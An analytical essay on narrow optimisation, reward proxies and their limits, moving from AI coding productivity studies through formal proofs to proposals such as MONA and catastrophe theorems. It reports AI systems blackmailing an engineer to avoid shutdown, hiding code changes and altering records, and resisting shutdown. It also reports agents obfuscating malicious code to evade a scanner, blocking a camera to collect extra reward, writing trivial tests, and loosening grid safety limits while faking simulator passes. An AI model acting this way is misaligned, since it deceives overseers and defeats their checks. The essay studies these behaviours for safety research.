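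*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result: building on agents' code often takes extra work after a single earlier change. Standard measures of code quality didn't explain this extra work well. The clearest sign in the code was a subtle change in the program's behaviour, which fits better with uncaught mistakes than with untidy code.

Neither comparison rules out harm over a longer period. In the upkeep example, neglect didn't produce a net loss until week 17, and the typical change in Pan and colleagues' sequences was only 17 lines long. Three such changes could leave a program slightly worse without making the next change noticeably harder. The agents that did the later work may also be able to work with code that a person would struggle to understand.

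### Twice as many changes, but few more releases

Companies use quick tests too. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

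Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. They also rose, though by less, among colleagues who weren't using AI. After allowing for that, the researchers' preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Splitting the same work into smaller pieces, the obvious way to cheat, would have shrunk it. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat.

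Review became much more automated, however. The company's total pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The flat revert rate is less reassuring than it seems, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and fewer people were looking. Comparing revert rates before and after the target assumes that faults were equally likely to be noticed in both periods, but the extra output had probably changed that likelihood. The target also didn't measure how well reviewers understood the code, which may matter only when something goes wrong much later.

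Other organisations show the same decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The rate for changes without detectable AI use had fallen almost as far, to 46 per cent of the early 2024 rate.

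Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how AI tools affect the writing, release and use of software. They combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved changes) by a cumulative 40, 140 and 180 per cent. But according to MIT Sloan, developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, and total usage did not rise.

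These findings don't contradict the doubling that He and colleagues observed. A merged pull request comes after a commit and before a release, and their study didn't measure how many finished products reached customers or whether anybody wanted them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by a weak link, meaning that human work elsewhere in the process holds back the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard economic formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

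$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where Y is output, A is AI's contribution and H is people's. If A rises from 1 to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26 per cent.

The formula doesn't identify which human task is the weak link. It could be review, but at the company He et al. studied, more code got through because people reviewed it less. Review is more likely to hold back releases in projects whose maintainers refuse to lower their standards.

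A lack of demand fits the app figures better. People have limited time to spend on apps, so total usage could stay flat even if every new app were excellent. Low demand is a weaker explanation for the small rise in releases, because developers can publish something that few people want, although some won't bother. Each release may also contain more changes than before, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. Some new projects may also need more time. The published figures don't show how much each of these factors contributes.

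Both studies omit the usefulness of the software, which neither commits nor merged pull requests measure. Longer observation would show whether more releases follow, but counting commits for another year wouldn't show whether anyone benefits from them.

### Scores on alignment tests

Developers also use tests to judge whether a model is safe. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas where they could achieve their goal only by doing something harmful. In some, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models often chose the harmful action.

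A developer can lower the rate of blackmail in such a test by training a model on very similar dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing this with older Claude models improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits of their behaviour. Training that looked less like the test worked better. One set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, reduced the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Some of these improvements carried over to very different situations.

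Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a news summary of the research, reports that training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail on one test from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice examples was as effective as training on 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

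This failure comes from optimising for a few test dilemmas and omitting how the model behaves everywhere else. A few dilemmas can represent a model's general conduct only if its training hasn't singled them out. A short horizon doesn't explain the failure, because the blackmail is visible in the transcript as soon as the test ends. Lack of ability doesn't explain it either, since the same models behaved better after different and much shorter training.

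With the broader training, a better test score did go with better behaviour elsewhere. But keeping test cases out of the training data may not keep the score informative for long. If a developer tries many training methods and keeps whichever scores best, the test becomes an objective again, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Audits have the same weakness once developers select for good audit results, and they cover only the situations somebody thought to include. In a later search through simulated workplaces, researchers publishing with Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a code change, which the blackmail test would not have revealed.

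### Whole freelance projects

If quick scores generally misdirected training, models should have improved on those scores without getting better at complete pieces of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check this. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

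According to Anthropic, the best score had risen to 41.3 per cent by November 2026. The index covers much of what an automated test leaves out, because someone comparing two finished projects can object to an ugly design or a misunderstood brief even if every file opens correctly.

So lack of ability must explain many of the failures in 2025, and further development removed them. The rise also makes it risky to apply METR's results to current models, since the newest model in its studies predates the index. Software scores have risen too. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), in which models build complete web applications from nothing, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5 per cent on December 3, 2026. Progress on extending existing code is harder to judge. Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026) lists a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol passed 10 of 30 stages, but it is unverified and covered only six problems.

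The higher scores don't prove that narrow objectives are enough. Developers train on a mixture of rewards, and OpenAI mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers in its account of GPT-4o. Some of the improvement may have come from adding features that earlier training omitted, which would support broader objectives.

The index also assesses projects only at delivery. If a client receives an attractive website that nobody can update a year later, the project still counts as a success. Researchers could test the longer horizon by requesting changes to the delivered projects some months later and comparing how much work those changes take on the agents' versions and on the professionals'. Pan and colleagues' paired design would suit this well, with far more than three changes and with both people and agents making them.

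## When narrow optimisation is adequate

Narrow optimisation suits some problems far better than others. A mathematical proof that passes a proof checker is correct, and confirming this doesn't take a long wait, whereas code that passes its tests may still be something no maintainer would merge. In a few cases, mathematicians have proved that narrow optimisation is good enough. The best-known guarantees cover choosing items one at a time and choosing actions for their immediate reward.

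### Gains that only shrink

Suppose a council can afford two library branches and wants as many villages as possible to have one nearby. Site A is near six villages, and sites B and C are near five each. B and C have no villages in common, but A shares three with each. A *greedy* method, which always picks the best next item, takes A first. Adding B or C then covers two more villages, for a total of eight. The best pair, B and C, covers ten.

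The greedy method got 80 per cent of the best total without looking ahead, and it could not have done much worse. Let f(S) be the value of a set of items S. The function f is *monotone* if adding an item never lowers the value. It is *submodular* if an item never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, whenever T contains all of S and x is not in T,

$$f(S\cup\{x\})-f(S)\;\ge\;f(T\cup\{x\})-f(T)$$

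The number of villages near a branch meets both conditions. Adding a branch never reduces that number, and the more branches there are, the more of the villages near a new one will already have a branch nearby.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if f is monotone and submodular and the empty set is worth 0, then k greedy choices achieve at least this fraction of the best possible value for a set of k items:

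$$1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k\;\ge\;1-\frac1e\;\approx\;0.63$$

The fraction is 75 per cent for two items and 65 per cent for ten, and it never falls below 63 per cent.

To prove this, suppose the greedy set is worth G and the best set of k items is worth M. Adding the whole best set to the greedy one would bring the value to at least M, a gain of at least M − G. Because an item's gain can only shrink as the set grows, the separate gains from those k items add up to at least M − G, so at least one item must add (M − G)/k or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much as that item. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of M.

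This guarantee holds only if choosing one option never makes another more valuable. Suppose a shopper may take two items from a left shoe, a right shoe and a hat. One shoe alone is worth nothing, the pair is worth 10 and the hat is worth 1. The greedy method takes the hat first. Adding a shoe then gains nothing, so the shopper leaves with 1 instead of 10, and would still leave with 1 if the pair were worth 1,000. Double-length lessons and project work also fail the condition, because each is worth more with the other. The guarantee also covers only the score. If the villagers don't use their new branches, 63 per cent of the best possible coverage may be worth very little.

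### Immediate rewards that include the future

Maximising only the immediate reward is exactly right when actions don't affect later situations, as in a contextual bandit. It can also be right when actions do affect later situations, provided that the immediate reward includes the value of what follows. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to construct such a reward.

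They were looking for a safe way to add bonuses for partial progress, which can have odd results. In one case they recount, a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving towards its goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start. Their solution, *potential-based reward shaping*, assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a run of T steps, almost everything in the discounted sum of the bonuses cancels:

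$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If every run ends in a state with potential 0, the bonuses always add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the system did on the way, so they can't change which policy is best. A system that reaches a milestone and then fails loses the bonus it gained.

Now let the potential be V*(s), the largest total reward that any policy can expect from s onwards. The average shaped reward for an action is then

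$$\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma V^*(s')\right]-V^*(s)$$

The first term is the value of taking the action now and acting perfectly afterwards. Since V*(s) is the highest value this term can have, the shaped reward is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A system that maximises only the immediate shaped reward will therefore choose optimally at every step.

Suppose a software assistant can either fix a button, which earns a reward of 1 this week and leads to nothing more, or update an old component, which earns nothing this week but allows a feature worth 10 next week. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the optimal value V* is 9 at the start, 10 after the update and 0 after the fix.

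| Action | Ordinary reward this week | Shaped reward this week |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the button | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −8 |
| Update the component | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |

A myopic assistant chooses the fix under the ordinary reward and the update under the shaped one.

This requires already knowing V*, which in effect means having solved the long-horizon problem. If the designer wrongly guesses that the state after the update is worth 1 instead of 10, the update's shaped reward is 0.1 lower than the fix's, so the myopic assistant fixes the button. An assistant that counts both weeks would still choose the update, because the mistaken potential cancels out in its total.

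In practice, designers use estimates of later value. Netflix's 14-day predictions, for example, matched the 63-day results about 95 per cent of the time. When the system's model of the future is inaccurate, a short planning horizon may even give better results than a long one.

### Answers that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be judged without estimating its later value, because a correct proof stays correct. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

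The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result is about 43.1 million lines long. The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 more serious discrepancies that the team had to resolve. One of these was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved that theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

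The agents started from a blueprint based on the existing human proof, so they already had many of the stepping stones. Lean could also check each intermediate result, so a mistake in one part could not pass unnoticed into the rest.

On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the obvious way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the exponent to be 2, which is the lowest possible value because the product has n² entries. When n is 10,000, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 3 means a trillion operations, 9/4 means a billion, and 2 means a hundred million.

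OpenAI had already published a matrix multiplication method with exponent 9/4 in October. Outside researchers re-proved that result, and Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November proof shows that no faster method exists. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof works by contradiction. A faster algorithm would let someone repeatedly compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

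Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat such a check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the Lean proof passed two checking programs.

Proofs are also becoming practical for ordinary software, where they used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Programmers often test such libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 of the entry points used for fuzzing. They rule out crashes,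 memory errors and failed internal checks for every input under 64 megabytes, whereas fuzzing covers only the inputs it tries.

### Open problems and open-ended problems

An open problem, meaning one that nobody has solved, can still have a clear standard of success. Before OpenAI's proof, nobody could have listed the ideas it would need, but mathematicians could already agree on what would count as a proof. The head teacher who wants a better school can't rely on similar agreement about what counts as better.

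When the standard of success is this clear, the usual simplifications do little harm. If people want to know whether a theorem is true, the objective omits nothing important, because a proof that passes the check settles the question. No later effect can reverse that result. It is also safe to hold everything else constant, because proving a theorem about matrices doesn't change their properties, whereas pupils change their behaviour when an exam starts to matter. The search can still fail, which wastes time and money, but nobody mistakes the failure for a success because it produces no proof.

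### What a proof leaves out

A proof establishes only the statement as written, which may differ from the one its writer meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept the proof.

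Checking the statement can be a large job. The meaning of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were too loose, the list would admit too much, making the theorem weaker but still provable.

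Sometimes the checked statement is narrower than the paper's. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture covers one of the paper's corollaries but not the conjecture. The paper's version of the 9/4 theorem allows algorithms that use division, but the Lean version excludes them. Maier considers this a small difference, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division leaves the exponent unchanged over infinite number systems.

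The gap between what Claude proved and what users want is wider for the software proofs. They apply to a model of one kind of processor and operating system, and they mainly show that the programs don't crash. An image library could have all the proved properties and still return a blank picture for every file.

Somebody also has to decide what is worth proving. Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, but a system told to prove this could have searched for ever. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. The number of theorems checked is another proxy, and it doesn't measure whether later mathematicians can build on the definitions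 or whether anyone can learn from the proofs.

### Tasks that are hard to score

METR has compared AI systems on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that need judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to one half. METR calls this length the "time horizon", which is different from the horizon of an objective. The time horizon on tasks with checkable answers doubles about every 3.6 months.

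For one of the judgement tasks, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier, but has now rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR presumably still would not use a borderline design.

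METR's study has only a few judgement tasks, so it gives a better idea of how far behind the models are than of how fast they are catching up. Data from real work also suggest a gap. OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original, checkable tasks. Faisal also reports estimates by the writer Ramez Naam of the length of real task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. These were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. The gap probably isn't only because real work is harder to check, since an employee's request may also depend on knowledge of the company that no test task requires.

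It is less clear whether progress on such tasks is slower. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly, and puts the lag at only a couple of years. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a demanding legal benchmark, but by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16 per cent. Another benchmark compares the scores that models and experts give to more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

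Todd is right that a lower score doesn't imply slower progress, and the legal results are hard to dismiss. But to plot these trends, someone first had to turn judgement into a number. In the benchmark of arguments, the right answer is whatever the experts decided, so a model that noticed a flaw they had all missed would lose marks. Fast progress on this benchmark shows that models are learning to agree with good judges. That is valuable and makes narrow optimisation usable on more tasks, but anything the judges overlook remains an omitted feature.

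### Conditions and warning signs

Few practical problems are as clear-cut as a theorem, so a designer has to consider each simplification separately. Neth's Actual Balance and Minimal Balance offer a partial test of whether a simplified objective is adequate.

Checking whether optimisation changes a variable it treats as constant requires a comparison group. For example, a platform's own data can't show whether its recommendations produced the tastes it now predicts. The table also includes choosing parts one at a time, which treats the other parts as constant.

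| Simplification | Condition under which it is harmless | Observation that would show the condition failing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | The people concerned would be content with the highest-scoring result | The score rises while independent reviewers, who can't see it, rate the results lower |
| Short horizon | Actions barely affect later situations, or the reward includes a good estimate of what follows | In a group that keeps the change for longer, the effect reverses or changes enough to alter the decision |
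| Other things held constant | They don't respond to the system, or respond too weakly to alter the best choice | People randomly assigned to use the system come to want or do different things from those who don't use it |
| Parts chosen one at a time | No part lowers the value, and gains only shrink as the set grows (the loss is then at most 37 per cent) | Two changes together gain more than the sum of their separate gains |
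| Search guided by the score | The search can reach the best solutions through rising scores, or can jump past the dips | A person or another search finds a much better solution whose early versions scored below the current best |

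## Limiting the optimisation or revising its objective

A designer who finds that one of these conditions fails can weaken the optimisation or change its objective. Researchers have proposed keeping the horizon short, replacing a proxy when it starts to fail, limiting the system's capability, and having the system evaluate its objective before it acts.

### Approval in place of outcomes

A short horizon can protect against reward hacking as well as cause errors. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward from a combination of steps that would not earn it separately. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward when they notice bad behaviour, which works only while they can notice it. In one example from the paper, an agent that has to make money online starts sending phishing emails.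 If the developers penalise the agent whenever a scanner finds malicious code, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

The name MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In situation s_i, the three kinds of training favour the action a that maximises these quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{ordinary: }&\;r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\\ \text{myopic: }&\;r(s_i,a)\\ \text{MONA: }&\;r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\end{aligned}$$

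Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer.

If the approval exactly matched the best achievable future reward, MONA would choose optimally, as the myopic assistant did with a perfectly shaped reward. If the approval matched the future reward a human expert would obtain, the agent would do at least as well as the expert.

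Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if a causal path runs from its action, through that variable, to the reward that training maximises. Such paths run through every later state and reward under ordinary training, but only through the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval under MONA. MONA therefore gives the agent no reason to set up an undeserved reward for a later step. It does give the agent a reason to win the overseer's approval, by misleading the overseer if necessary.

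An agent may also hack without an incentive to do so. The first step of a hack might happen to look good to the overseer, which would make the remaining steps easy to reach. Some agents in Krueger and colleagues' game gave up immediate reward for later reward even though their discount factor was 0.

### Trivial tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, and that score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

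Suppose trivial tests and thorough tests are equally valid, so both earn a reward of 0.1, but the program passes all the trivial tests and only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. The total reward over both steps is 1.1 for trivial tests and 0.7 for thorough tests, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.1 in either case.

Over ten runs with each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA, which used the same scores, but it produced programs that did worse on good tests the researchers had held back. The model trained the ordinary way had learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them easy to pass. The set-up is artificial, since the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. MONA also gave the model no positive incentive to write thorough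 tests, so its success probably depended on the model writing reasonable ones from the start.

A small grid world shows the effect of the horizon more directly. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. With perfect approval, an agent with a one-step horizon did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, agents with very short horizons failed the task, but a somewhat longer horizon still gave good results without hacking.

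Perfect approval is rarely available. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with a learned estimate, calculated as the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking. The table compares the best result with data the original team released.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
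| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval had far less training, so its low figure of 11.9 per cent may have little to do with the approval. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely manages one box has had little chance to discover how to score with two.

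### What a short horizon gives up

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can likewise flatter someone in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how small those steps would need to be for a system far more capable than people.

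MONA also loses good strategies that overseers can't foresee. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. Giving up such strategies would be pointless in Go or in a search for computer-checked proofs, because the objective is exactly what the designers want. It makes more sense when nobody can tell whether a surprising plan is brilliant or a hack.

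An intermediate horizon can produce worse results than a short one. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They designed it for a time when developers can no longer do so.

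### Whether feedback should use outcomes

MONA relies on forecasts, which Liang and colleagues distrust because a chatbot can raise a rater's forecast by misleading the rater. They trained models on hindsight ratings in the simulated shop alone, and these models also improved on three general benchmarks, which cover problems such as false statements and flattery. Models trained on immediate ratings became worse than before training.

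Farquhar and colleagues class flattery as a single-step hack and would rather address it by improving oversight. They argue that feedback based on outcomes brings back multi-step hacking, and they rank ways of giving approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is to reward an action only if it would help the overseers complete the task themselves. A looser rule is to reward an action for how useful it looks, assuming that the agent will carry on with the task. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might realise that trivial tests lead to high scores and bid up the approval. Basing approval on simulated outcomes is riskier still, and basing it on real outcomes turns MONA back into ordinary training.

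Each side is right about its own examples. The shop's chatbot can change what the shopper believes about a television but not whether the set has 8K resolution, so the outcome is a more trustworthy signal than the shopper's forecast. In the programming task, the agent writes the tests that determine the outcome, so waiting for the result makes the feedback worse. A designer therefore has to judge whether the agent can more easily corrupt the forecast or the outcome, though a capable agent on a long task may be able to corrupt both.

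### Replacing the proxy or stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimisation can reach the best possible state if someone keeps changing the proxy in the right way. Their method uses each feature's *sensitivity*, which is the true value gained by spending a little more of the shared resource on it. The proxy always consists of the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while the others stay fixed. In the happiness and beauty example, at (4, 2), a little more of the resource adds four times as much value when spent on beauty as on happiness, so the system should shift some from happiness to beauty. At about (3.32, 3.32), the sensitivities are equal, so shifting the resource either way no longer adds value.

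Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this remedy requires. Someone has to be able to measure every feature, know how much each one affects the true value in every state, and hold the omitted features constant. The proof also relies on the overly strong Compactness condition. Using several proxies at once can help, but they may all miss the same feature.

A less demanding remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop when things get worse, look for a better proxy and start again. It requires people to know only whether the true value is rising or falling. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. This remedy doesn't guarantee the best outcome or even an improvement, because the true value may fall from the first step.

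People may also learn about a decline too late. Suppose the manager of the software assistant that skips upkeep plans to stop it once its weekly output drops below the 5 units that an even split would produce. Output falls below that level in week 8. By the end of that week, the software's condition has fallen to 0.43, and restoring it would take nine weeks of nothing but upkeep.

A decline can also have an unrelated cause. If a flu epidemic makes pupils miserable in the term a school adopts a new timetable, the head teacher might abandon a timetable that was helping. A comparison group would separate the two effects, but a single school doesn't have one. Finally, stopping works only if the system lets people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that language models resist shutdown in tests, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth considers this problem more tractable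 than finding the right proxy for every state.

### Catastrophe from competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that some limit on capability is essential as long as the objective stays fixed. They claim that a sufficiently competent agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it has a fixed *consequentialist* objective, which scores only outcomes and not how the agent reaches them.

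One of their examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on how many outages occur and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent reduces them by loosening the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but nobody could list every trick in advance. An incompetent agent would be much safer, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

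Marklund and colleagues model an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. They compare its results with two baselines. The first is a policy based on no information, such as the output of an untrained network, which achieves little but does little harm. The second is a perfectly competent agent with an arbitrary goal, which does much worse because it rearranges the world to suit that goal. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true value falls below a threshold between these baselines, so a catastrophe can be only slightly worse than what an untrained network would achieve.

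Let v be the threshold, and let b be the average true value that the best arbitrary goal achieves, plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a competent agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To keep the agent's results above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true value:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

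The theorem mainly requires that knowing the true value of one outcome doesn't help the designer estimate the true value of any other, and that what people value is independent of what is attainable.

A variation on the paper's toy case shows why the number of bits can be huge. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and one in a million is attainable, and only the agent can tell which ones are attainable. If the designer places 1,000 safe outcomes at the top of the ranking, the chance that any of them is attainable is only 0.1 per cent. If none is, the agent takes the first attainable outcome further down, where the designer has given no guidance, and that outcome has only a 1 per cent chance of being safe. Even with a million safe outcomes at the top, the chance that at least one is attainable is only 63 per cent.

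### Testing the theorem's conditions

Suppose the safe outcomes in the toy case are exactly those whose number is a multiple of 100. The designer can state this rule in a few words, and the agent can then choose a safe outcome every time. The theorem's independence condition rules out any such pattern, but real preferences have many patterns. For example, someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others.

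The estimate for coding agents also looks too high. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough. With v at 0.5, b at 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or less than 300 megabytes. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare if every meaningless stream of data counts as an outcome, but a short rule could exclude most of those streams.

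A second theorem allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same true value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. If one group were "the power stays on and the safety limits are unchanged", a competent agent could almost always reach it, so p would be near 1 and the same v and b would give a bound of only two or three bits. Marklund and colleagues keep p small by assuming that the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable, which is hard to believe of a large group. But a group this broad would include outcomes that people would hate for other reasons, so the groups would have to be narrower. The theorem doesn't specify how narrow, and how worrying the result is depends largely on that.

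The theorem also assumes a gap between the baselines. This gap almost disappears for an agent whose permissions confine it to one spreadsheet, because it can't do much damage with an arbitrary goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes several barriers between a dangerous capability and irreversible harm, including restricted permissions, a decision not to deploy the system, and containment of a failure. A very capable agent might get past them, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

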